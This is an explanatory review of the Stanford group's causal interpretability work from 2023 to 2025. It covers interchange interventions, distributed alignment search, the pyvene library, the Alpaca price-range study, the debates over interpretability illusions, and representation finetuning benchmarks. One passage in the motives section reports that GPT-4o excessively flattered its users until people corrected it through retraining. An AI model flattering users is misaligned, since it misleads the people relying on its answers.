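# Causal interpretability research by Christopher Potts's Stanford group, 2023 to 2025

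## The group, its central idea and the pyvene library

Causal interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how neural networks, mostly language models, work by changing their internal state and observing how the output changes. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. In a Transformer, the standard design, each token position also has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Anyone who has the model can print all of these numbers, but it is hard to explain from them, in terms a person could use, why the model gave one answer and not another.

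Since 2020, a group at Stanford University around Christopher Potts, who came to AI from linguistics, has developed a theory for such accounts and tools for testing them. Potts and Thomas Icard supervised Atticus Geiger's doctoral thesis, *Uncovering and inducing interpretable causal structure in deep learning models* (2023), and Noah Goodman was on the committee. Geiger then worked at the Pr(Ai)²R Group, an interpretability research group, and kept publishing with the Stanford team. Potts also advises Zhengxuan Wu, the lead author of much of the software, and Aryaman Arora. Jing Huang, also at Stanford, later led the RAVEL benchmark.

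The group's stated motives have shifted. An early explainer, Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, starts from the questions people ask before they deploy a model, such as whether it is robust, fair to different groups and safe. In an October 2023 talk, *Causal abstraction for faithful, human-interpretable model explanations*, Potts (2023) gave trust, safety, reliability and bias as reasons for the work, but admitted that the field was far from offering "even tightly circumscribed guarantees of safety and trust". Potts (2025) went further that August in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writing that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. The example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it with further training and a new system prompt. As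 far as is publicly known, analysis of activations played no part. Potts still recommended a serious long-term investment in interpretability, but advised the field to diversify away from safety. The remaining reasons for the work are better models, the need for scientific theories in AI, and what the methods offer linguistics and cognitive science.

### Interventions instead of probes

Around 2020, researchers studying the internals of a language model usually trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

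In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) wrote 2,678 sentence pairs that differ in a single noun and tested whether models could tell if one sentence implies the other. Adding "not" reverses the direction of the implication: holding flowers implies holding plants, but not holding plants implies not holding flowers. BERT, an early Transformer, got 2.2% of the negated pairs right after ordinary training and 90% after some further training on such pairs. A short program can also solve the task by working out how the two nouns relate and flipping the result if "not" is present. Probe results were consistent with BERT having learned that program, but they could not show whether BERT used the noun relation. To test this, the researchers changed BERT's activations, and on large subsets of the data the effects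 matched the program's predictions.

They used the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. One runs the model on one input (the base) while setting some of its activations to the values they take on another (the source). Jesse Vig and colleagues had published the technique for neural networks slightly earlier in 2020. Geiger arrived at it independently, according to Potts's *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of notes to a comic rap about the field's quarrels.

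In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues turned the operation into a general method, which they explained with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum at some internal location, and then adds z. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the algorithm's answer for the base is 6. Replacing the base's intermediate sum (3) with the source's (9) changes that answer to 9 + 3 = 12. Copying the activation at the suspected location from the source run into the base run tests whether the network behaves the same way. An output of 12 is one piece of evidence for the hypothesis. If the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs, the location has the same causal role as x + y.

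This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, in which a simple algorithm is a faithful higher-level description of a network when matching interventions on both have matching effects. More exactly, there must be a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's variables such that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same thing as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Large networks almost never fully meet this standard, so the group reports interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

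The same 2021 paper contains the group's sharpest argument against probes. Geiger and colleagues built a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. A probe's accuracy alone therefore cannot establish what a model is doing. The group still used probes to decide where to look.

At the end of 2021, Geiger, Wu and colleagues turned the test into a training signal. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, they introduced interchange intervention training, which adjusts a network's weights until it responds to interventions as a chosen algorithm would.

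### Distributed alignment search

The method still required researchers to guess which activations to swap, and a large model has an enormous number of candidates. It also assumed that each variable of the algorithm is stored in its own set of neurons, although connectionist researchers had argued since the 1980s that one neuron can help represent several concepts.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, March 2023) uses a toy network to show that an algorithm's variables can be stored in a coordinate system that does not line up with the neurons, so assuming that they do line up can mislead. The network correctly computes "p and q" from two inputs coded as 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the neurons sum to more than 1.8. If the first neuron's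 value for the source input (1, 1) is copied into the network's run on the base input (0, 1), the algorithm predicts "true", since both inputs should now count as 1. But the neurons sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If the hidden vector is rotated back by 20 degrees before the swap, each coordinate holds exactly one input, and every prediction is correct.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a coordinate system by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks. Let b be the base activation, s the source activation, and R a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length one. The intervention replaces b with

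b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Rb and Rs measure how far the base and source activations extend along the chosen directions, and Rᵀ converts their difference, Rs − Rb, into an edit of the full vector. If b = (3, 1), s = (1, 5) and R is the single direction (0.6, 0.8), then Rb = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 and Rs = 0.6 + 4.0 = 4.6. The difference is 2, so the edit is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and the new activation is (4.2, 2.6). The new activation matches the source's 4.6 along the chosen direction and is unchanged from the base at right angles to it.

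To learn R, the researcher uses the hypothesised algorithm to label many base–source pairs with the output that should follow the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts R to reduce the model's errors under the intervention, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher still has to choose the number of directions by hand. Wu and colleagues automated this choice two months later with Boundless DAS, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023).

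The DAS paper tested the method on a small network that outputs whether the objects within each pair are equal in both pairs or unequal in both, written (w = x) = (y = z). For the hypothesis that the network computes both inner equalities, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons and about 0.5 for chance. DAS reached only 0.67 in the second layer, so it does not succeed in every layer.

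On the negation task with BERT, DAS again scored 1.00 for a variable recording whether one noun entails the other. But when Geiger and colleagues searched inside the subspace they had found, they could split it almost perfectly into the identity of one noun and the identity of the other. At that point, BERT was storing the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them. A variable can therefore get a perfect score at a location where the network does not compute it.

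These figures are also the best of three runs, measured on the data used to fit R. The brute-force scores printed for BERT are identical to those of the equality network, which looks like a copying error, so that comparison is best ignored. As a check, the group ran DAS on untrained networks that answer at random. DAS could do nothing with small networks, but IIA rose as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the input. The group took these results as confirmation that DAS cannot create behaviour from random structure, but the rise is a concern for anyone planning to use DAS on very wide models.

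### Sparse autoencoders and the difference in aim

The best-known alternative starts from much the same picture, features as directions in activation space, and goes about finding them in another way. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to copy activations through a bottleneck of a peculiar sort. Potts gives the standard form:

h = f(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x′ = W_D h + b_D

x is the activation, and h is a much longer vector in which only a few entries should be non-zero. W_E and W_D are learned weight matrices, b_E and b_D are learned offsets, and f is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction x′ towards x and, in the classic version, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in h. Each column of W_D is one feature in the learned dictionary, and h records which features are active and how strongly.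 Researchers usually have a language model label each feature.

An SAE is attractive because it is trained without human labels and may turn up features that nobody thought to look for. DAS requires a hypothesis, because it tests a variable that the researcher has named in advance. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model stores a country's capital along one direction can use DAS to test this directly.

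Potts doubts that discovery is as free of supervision as this suggests. Researchers fix the size of h beforehand, and nobody has shown that the most important concepts reliably emerge. Researchers also adjust the set-up until the features look right, which is a form of supervision. Nor does the penalty settle how a concept is represented, since it is the same whether the concept is held at strength 2 in one entry or split between two entries at strength 1. SAEs are also expensive, and Potts estimates that the training compute for reproducing Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's large public collection, would cost more than $200,000. Potts is a party to this dispute, but in the same notes he concedes that DAS has a real weakness. It needs carefully matched pairs of inputs, and whoever constructs them may bias them in favour of the hypothesis.

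*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the group's theory paper, tries to unify both approaches. The group submitted it to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in January 2023, and it was published in May 2025. Older theories of causal abstraction dealt with interventions that overwrite a variable completely, which cannot isolate a quantity spread over overlapping sets of neurons. The paper allows more general edits and identifies a well-behaved class of them, in which edits to different variables can be made in either order and only the later of two edits to the same variable counts. It describes activation patching, SAEs, DAS and steering (changing a model's output by editing its activations as it runs) in these terms. The SAE case shows why a common language helps. Reading h is correlational, like probing, but writing x′ back into the model is an intervention,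 and its effects can be checked like those of any other.

### pyvene

These experiments need code that pauses a model partway through, changes a few numbers and lets it continue. Until 2024, most projects used their own code for this. In January 2024, the group released pyvene, a free library for models built in PyTorch, the most common framework. Wu, Geiger and colleagues described the library that March in *pyvene* (2024).

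A pyvene user first writes a configuration, a short dictionary that names the layer, the component within it (such as the output of the whole block or of its feed-forward part) and the type of intervention. When running the model, the user supplies the base text, any source texts, the token positions and, if needed, the individual dimensions to change. Static interventions follow a fixed rule, such as setting values to zero, adding noise or copying from a source. In one demonstration, adding the word vector for "happy" or "sad" at every layer of a tiny story-writing model changed the story's mood. Trainable interventions, such as the built-in DAS, have parameters that are fitted by gradient descent. Users can also chain interventions, carrying an activation from one run into a second and the result into a third.

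The paper's first case study repeats a well-known experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on where GPT2-XL stores facts. In about 20 lines, the code adds noise to the words "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer gives the right city, then restores the clean activations piece by piece to find which ones recover the right answer.

The other study compares probes with interventions. The researchers gave Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, sentences of the form "Sarah walked because she", with 57 different names, and looked for gender at every layer and token position. Linear probes scored 100% almost everywhere, but a one-dimensional DAS intervention changed the pronoun at far fewer places. The task is very simple, but the result reproduces the group's 2021 argument about probes in a model with billions of parameters.

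Because the configuration is data rather than code, a user can save an intervened model with one command and upload it to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, where others can load it. This is the main difference from nnsight, in which researchers write interventions as Python code that executes during the run. TransformerLens, also popular, loads language models into its own Transformer class with built-in access points. This is convenient for the designs it covers, but pyvene wraps existing PyTorch models and also handles recurrent networks, which reuse the same component at every time step. Wu and colleagues published no speed comparison, and they acknowledge that pyvene's flexibility makes it somewhat less computationally efficient.

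Pyvene's uptake has been respectable for a research tool. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *pyvene* page showed 732 GitHub stars, 2,079 downloads in the preceding month and one other package that depends on the library. Another tracker, depscope's *pyvene* page, showed 1,004 downloads a week in May 2026. These download counts include automated installations, so the number of users is surely smaller. The group's later work belongs to the same line of software. Pyvene's *Who are we?* page describes the library as "where we started" and then lists pyreft, for representation finetuning, and the AxBench benchmark.

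Maintenance of pyvene has slowed. PyPI, the Python package index, lists 17 releases, seven of them from the first month. Although the project page advertised "active development" in mid-November 2026, the newest version was still 0.1.8, released on 26 May 2025.

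## Finding an algorithm inside Alpaca, and whether such findings can be trusted

Ordinary DAS needs a separate training run for each number of directions a variable might occupy. An activation of 1,024 numbers could require 1,024 runs, so researchers try only a handful of possibilities and may miss the right one. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale*, learns the number of directions together with the rotation.

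Both methods rotate the base and source activations into new coordinates. Ordinary DAS then copies a fixed block of coordinates from the source to the base, while Boundless DAS mixes the two. Coordinate k of the result is

(1 − m_k)(Rb)_k + m_k(Rs)_k

where the weight m_k depends on two learned boundaries, l and u:

m_k = σ((k − l)/β) × σ((u − k)/β)

σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how blurred the boundaries are. With β = 2, a coordinate two places inside the lower boundary (and far from the upper one) gets a weight of 0.73, and a coordinate two places outside it gets 0.27. Because the weights change smoothly, gradient descent can move the boundaries. β shrinks during training, and by β = 0.2 the same two weights are practically 1 and 0. For the final evaluation the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1, so what they score is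 an ordinary DAS intervention.

### The price-tagging experiment

The group tried the method on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and Alpaca should say "yes" only if the amount lies in the range. For a range of $1.30 to $8.55, $3.50 should get a "yes" and $9.50 a "no". The researchers kept each range's width between $2.50 and $7.50 because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside those limits. Within them, it was right 85% of the time.

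They compared four algorithms. Each solves the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone cannot show which one it uses.

| Algorithm | What it works out on the way | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
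| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | Both bounds, as a single interval | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

Suppose the base prompt has a range of 2.00 to 6.00 and an amount of 1.00, so the right answer is "no". In the source prompt, the amount is above the lower bound. If Alpaca uses the left-boundary algorithm, copying that fact from the source run into the base run should produce a "yes", because 1.00 is also below 6.00. The two boundary algorithms predicted the results of such swaps far better than the other candidates. The two are compatible, since one describes more of the computation than the other.

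The scores are the best across all the layers and token positions tried, and across three training runs with different random seeds. The researchers argue that gradient descent can get stuck, so the best run comes closest to the best possible alignment. That is reasonable, but it biases the scores somewhat upward.

The boundary algorithms score high around layer 10 near the end of the amount and in later layers at the last token of the prompt, with lower scores in between. The researchers conclude that Alpaca checks the boundaries at the first location and later copies the result to the second. The failure of bracket identity is only limited evidence against that algorithm, because the search covered only the tokens from the amount onwards. Alpaca needs both bounds and may well represent them together at the earlier tokens that state them.

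For each variable, the learned boundaries enclosed a subspace covering 5–10% of the activation, or about 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions. A yes-or-no value could fit in one dimension, so these subspaces may also contain other information.

A rotation matrix for Alpaca has 16.8 million entries, so it could easily overfit. When the researchers replaced the learned rotation with a random one, IIA for the left-and-right algorithm at layer 10 fell from 0.83 to 0.53. They also ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA with random weights, which cannot do the task. IIA reached 0.69, about the same as always giving the most frequent answer (0.66). The method even found a subspace that made this model answer "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". But these alignments scored 0 on every transfer test and on a second random model.

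Alpaca's alignments did transfer. After training on the fixed range 5.49–8.49, the left-boundary alignment scored 0.95 on the equally wide range 2.51–5.51. The left-and-right alignment scored 0.83 both when the researchers put unrelated text before the instruction and when they changed the answers to "True" and "False". With the changed answers, the losses were mostly in the top layers at the last token, where the model presumably computes its output word. Even on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the best IIA was 0.71, and the pattern across layers and positions resembled the original one. The transfer results are better evidence than the 0.90, since only they clearly separated Alpaca from a random network.

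### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can pass a transfer test and still be misleading, because a DAS intervention may create a variable that the model does not normally use. The paper names the Alpaca study among those it criticizes.

Their illustration is a network with three hidden units that returns its input. For an input x, the hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output.

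With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no component along the third unit, changes the base state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as a successful patch of the third unit would give. This happens because the patch uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second, which is zero on every normal input.

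To look for this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to copy the other name. The feed-forward layer in between contributes almost nothing.

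DAS nevertheless found a direction in that feed-forward layer that removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, on test sentences with new names and templates. Copying the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference. The layer's output weights map at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions to zero (the null space). When the researchers kept only the part of the direction outside the null space (the row-space part), the effect fell to 13.5%. In the residual stream, DAS found a direction whose effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5% under a similar test. An effect above 100% reverses the average preference. The researchers advised searching the residual stream and checking what the other parts of the model do with the result.

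Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction will often lie partly in the null space. To show this, they applied the row-space test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right one. The row-space part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies even this correct direction as an illusion.

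The 1.8 is wrong because the patching formula assumes a direction of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45. Rescaled to length one, it gives 5, the full effect. A footnote in the reply wrongly says that rescaling would make the good direction look even worse. Even with rescaling, though, the test cannot tell the two directions apart in the toy network. The output there is a single number, so the row space is a single line, and the row-space part of the "bad" direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies on that line too. That part gives 2.6 at its raw length and also gives 5 at length one. GPT-2's feed-forward layer has a row space of up to 768 dimensions, where different directions can have quite different row-space parts, so the toy calculation is little evidence for or against the test in the real model.

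The reply's other points are stronger. The suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues give a range of 0 to 4.2% for the feed-forward locations. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so anyone judging by IIA would consider the search a failure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that three such components together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise Makelov and colleagues' experiment on facts, in which DAS made a larger GPT-2 place a landmark in the wrong city. Each direction in that experiment was fitted to a single pair of facts, so it may simply return the source's answer.

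The two sides hardly disagree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues reran the name task, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward layer. Geiger had helped with the critics' paper and is a co-author of the version published in 2024. The remaining disagreement is about whether an explanation of the model should include a pathway that only an intervention can activate. If the aim is to describe what the model does on ordinary inputs, there seems to be little reason to include it. The Alpaca search was done in the residual stream, where the critics thought DAS was safest.

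### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) weakened that reassurance in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They start from an oddity in published results, which is that copying only a subspace learned by DAS often changes the output more than copying the entire activation that contains it. For example, copying the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues presented as a success changed the predicted name in 74.8% of cases, compared with 54.8% for copying the whole residual stream at the same place.

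Their explanation is that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can beat the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. For a single pair of inputs, let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w measure how sensitive the output is to each number in the activation. Copying everything changes the output by w·Δ, and the most effective single direction changes it by

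½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

which is larger unless w and Δ point the same way. In the three-unit network, with inputs 1 and 5, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1). Copying all three units changes the output by 4, as it should. The best direction changes it by 8.3, so the network outputs 9.3, when even the source input would only have given 5.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so it tends to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Just before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching the input. On a movie-review task, DAS with cross-entropy had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect, depending on the model. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of switching the input. Inside the network,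 cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at most locations, including some where copying the whole state had no significant effect. These locations were in the residual stream, and the extra effect came mostly through attention.

IIA counts only whether the answer changes, so it hides some of this excess, but the excess can still inflate it. Alpaca's best IIA of 0.90 is above its accuracy of 0.85. The original explanation was that a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than its own computation would have, but the training objective may have produced part of the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of swapping each learned subspace with that of copying the whole activation at the same place, which would help to decide between these explanations. They also describe CDAS, an attempted fix by Bao and colleagues (2026). It trains the same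 kind of swap to match the source run's whole distribution over next words, but even this objective can miss the true effect.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

These disputes concern rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction allows the alignment map to be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that solves the task. Without limits on the map, then, causal abstraction cannot show which algorithm a network uses.

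The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every layer must have some activation that leads to each possible output. The network must be large enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, and it must solve the task. Roughly, each activation then identifies the input that produced it, so a complicated enough map can recover the value of any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the map can also produce an activation that yields the required answer, so the result hardly depends on the network.

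Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, using reversible neural networks in place of the rotation. On the original DAS paper's task of comparing two pairs of objects, rotations had worked well in early layers and poorly in the third. The flexible maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, so their scores could not be used to locate the variables. They still scored above 80% on an untrained network. On the task with Mary and John, they reached 100% on language models with random weights. As a model with 410 million parameters was trained, the rotation's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most flexible map was near-perfect from the first training step.

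One algorithm, which only stores the first object, stayed at about 50% with every map, probably because the maps were too small. The flexible map also failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

This does not refute DAS, which is restricted to rotations, but it means that a DAS result depends on an assumption about how networks store information, and the experiment cannot justify that assumption by itself. The assumption is not always true. Potts, Geiger and other researchers found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a plainly non-linear way. Researchers who insist on linear maps may therefore miss real structure, but if they drop the restriction, they can find anything.

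Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) responded in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by connecting the theorem to an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that a neural network similarly implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, because the map shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that not every such implementation is explanatory. In their view, a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, which a contrived map will not do.

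They support this by noting that Sutter and colleagues found the contrived maps hard to learn. That was true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but the flexible maps did very well on the others. The failure on new names in Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports the argument better. Accepting the answer also means giving up the hope that a high IIA could by itself establish which algorithm a network uses. They leave open how much generalisation is enough and over which inputs, and they expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between kinds of system.

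Whether such findings predict a model's behaviour can at least be tested. Huang and colleagues (2025), whose work Geiger and colleagues discuss, used linear maps to locate variables and then predicted how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as the price task with amounts in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Knowing where the variables are helped to predict behaviour on variants where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model succeeds when it applies its existing algorithm to the unfamiliar prompt.

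## Representation finetuning and its results on tasks

DAS edits activations to test a hypothesis about a model. In *ReFT* (2024), the Stanford group used almost the same edit to train models for tasks, a method it called representation finetuning (ReFT). Finetuning means training an already trained model further on examples of a task. Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many people train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged.

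LoRA is the usual add-on. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix M, LoRA instead computes Mx + BAx and trains only the two thin matrices A and B. After training, the user can add BA to M, so the finetuned model runs as fast as the original. DoRA, a later variant, learns the size and direction of the weight changes separately.

### From a swap to a learned edit

A DAS swap adds Rᵀ(Rs − Rb) to the base activation, so it needs a source input to supply the new value, Rs. An ordinary task comes with no source input. LoReFT, the main version of ReFT, therefore computes the new value from the current activation h, as Wh + b, and changes h to

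h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here b is a learned offset, not the base activation. In the earlier DAS example, a source input supplied the value 4.6, which moved the activation (3, 1) to (4.2, 2.6). LoReFT can make the same edit without a source input. If training produces W = (1, 1) and b = 0.6, then Wh + b = 3 + 1 + 0.6 = 4.6.

LoReFT keeps the model's own weights fixed and fits R, W and b to the task's correct answers, so it does not need a hypothesised algorithm either.

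The edits act on the residual stream at the first few and last few tokens of the prompt. The user chooses the number of tokens, the layers and the rank (the number of directions in R). The group chose these settings for its commonsense and arithmetic tests using 300 held-out school maths problems. It edited all 32 layers of LLaMA-7B, with one edit per layer shared by the start and end of the prompt. At rank 8, R and W each hold 8 × 4,096 numbers and b holds 8, which makes 65,544 per layer and 2,097,408 in total. That is 0.031% of the model's 6.7 billion parameters, as the group reports. LoRA trained 0.826% in the same comparison, about 27 times as many.

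A simpler variant, DiReFT, drops the subtraction of Rh and no longer requires the directions to be perpendicular and of length one:

h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

At equal rank, LoReFT and DiReFT can make exactly the same edits, although DiReFT looks less constrained. In LoReFT, W is freely chosen, so W − R can be any matrix and the subtraction doesn't restrict the edit. Any W₂ can also be rewritten with perpendicular directions if W₁ and b are adjusted to compensate. The methods differ only in how training proceeds. Consistent with this, LoReFT averaged 42.6 in the group's own arithmetic tests, compared with 42.9 without the subtraction and 42.4 without the perpendicular directions. Removing Wh, which makes the new value the same for every input, lowered the average to 37.1. The subtraction and the perpendicular directions, which LoReFT inherited from DAS, therefore contribute little to its scores.

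### The 2024 results

| Test | Model | LoRA | DoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, average of eight datasets | LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 78.1 | 80.2 |
| Commonsense, average of eight datasets | Llama-3 8B | 80.8 | 85.2 | 86.6 |
| Arithmetic, average of four datasets | LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | – | 42.6 |
| Arithmetic, average of four datasets | LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | – | 49.6 |
| Alpaca-Eval, win rate | Llama-2 7B | 81.5 | – | 85.6 |

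On commonsense questions, LoReFT beat every other method on average. About half of its lead over DoRA on LLaMA-7B came from one dataset, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely ending for a passage. In Alpaca-Eval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. LoReFT won 85.6% of these comparisons, more than full finetuning (80.9%), and still won 81.9% after training on only 1,000 examples for 18 minutes.

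LoReFT did clearly worse than LoRA on arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, LLaMA-7B scored 26.0 with LoReFT and 37.5 with LoRA. LoReFT scored higher on AQuA, 21.4 to 18.9, but those questions have five options, so both scores are close to what guessing would get.

The group took the LoRA and DoRA scores in the table from earlier papers and did not run most of the competing methods itself, which could bias the comparison either way. Some papers on parameter-efficient finetuning choose their settings using the test questions, which inflates their scores, but the group avoided this. However, it trained LoReFT for six passes over the commonsense data, while the competing methods were trained for three. With three passes, LoReFT still scored 79.5 on LLaMA-7B, so the extra training does not explain its lead.

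Poorly tuned baselines are a more serious worry. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA and its variants and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate (the size of each training step). When they properly tuned LoRA and nine variants, including DoRA, the best scores were within 1–2% of each other. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also found that the advantages of some variants shrink as plain LoRA's learning rate approaches its best value. Neither result concerns ReFT directly. But if DoRA is barely better than a well-tuned LoRA, LoRA's score of 74.7 is probably too low, and LoReFT's real lead on LLaMA-7B was closer to 2 points than to 5.5.

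### Later comparisons

Later papers compared the methods on newer models. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) trained on only 200 examples and tuned the settings for each method. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tried five learning rates per method on six reasoning tasks. *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) focused on maths. *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from the Stanford group itself, trained models on Tülu-3, a general instruction dataset. All four papers used a version of Llama-3.1-8B. Where a paper tried several ranks, the table gives the best score.

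| Comparison | Task | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Commonsense | 66.6 | 66.0 |
| Lai and colleagues | Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42.1 | 40.9 |
| Adila and colleagues | Six reasoning tasks | 69.7 | 66.9 |
| Adila and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Liang and colleagues | Simpler maths | 85.2 | 76.7 |
| Liang and colleagues | Harder maths | 52.6 | 42.6 |
| Lanpouthakoun and colleagues | After Tülu-3 training | 51.3 | 52.7 |

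ReFT no longer leads LoRA on commonsense reasoning, and it is further behind on other models. With Qwen2.5-7B, Lai and colleagues measured 78.3 for LoRA, 72.7 for ReFT and 78.7 for the model without finetuning. Adila and colleagues tested four models and found that ReFT trailed LoRA by 3 to 9 points on average, though LoRA trained over ten times as many parameters. ReFT's results on instruction-following have held up better. It is about level with LoRA, since the half-point difference on AlpacaEval 2.0 is within the margin of error, but nobody has reproduced a lead close to the four points reported in 2024.

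All of these researchers except the Stanford group were promoting new methods of their own. That gives them a reason to make both LoRA and ReFT look weak, but no obvious reason to favour LoRA over ReFT. The method that Adila and colleagues propose is also very close to DiReFT. Its linear form edits the residual stream after every layer, uses the same number of parameters as their ReFT baseline, and came within 1 point of full finetuning on average. Because the two kinds of edit can express nearly the same functions, ReFT's poor results there probably come from which tokens it edits or how it trains, rather than from editing activations as such.

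Hill (2025), in *HEFT*, tested LoRA followed by LoReFT on yes-or-no questions with Llama-2-7B. LoReFT alone, with one edit at a single layer, reached 83.4% accuracy. LoRA alone reached 85.1% but took about three times as long to train. The combination reached 85.5%, only about 14 more correct answers out of 3,270 than LoRA alone.

### Why arithmetic is hard for ReFT

The group suggested in 2024 that LoReFT did worse on maths than on commonsense tasks because maths answers are longer. A commonsense answer is a few tokens long, while a maths answer includes several steps of working. LoReFT edits only the prompt, so its influence may fade as the model writes. The group also thought that the maths tasks were harder.

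Liang and colleagues confirmed the weakness but explained it differently. LoReFT averaged below LoRA in all ten of their comparisons and below the original model in nine. LoRA rarely improved these models much either, so the comparison partly measures how much damage training did. To find the cause, they had a finetuned model write the opening of a solution and the original model finish it. The original model did worse than it did alone, and its results got worse as the opening got longer. They also found that the edits disturbed the direction that encodes the size of numbers in the model, and argued that these errors build up over a long answer.

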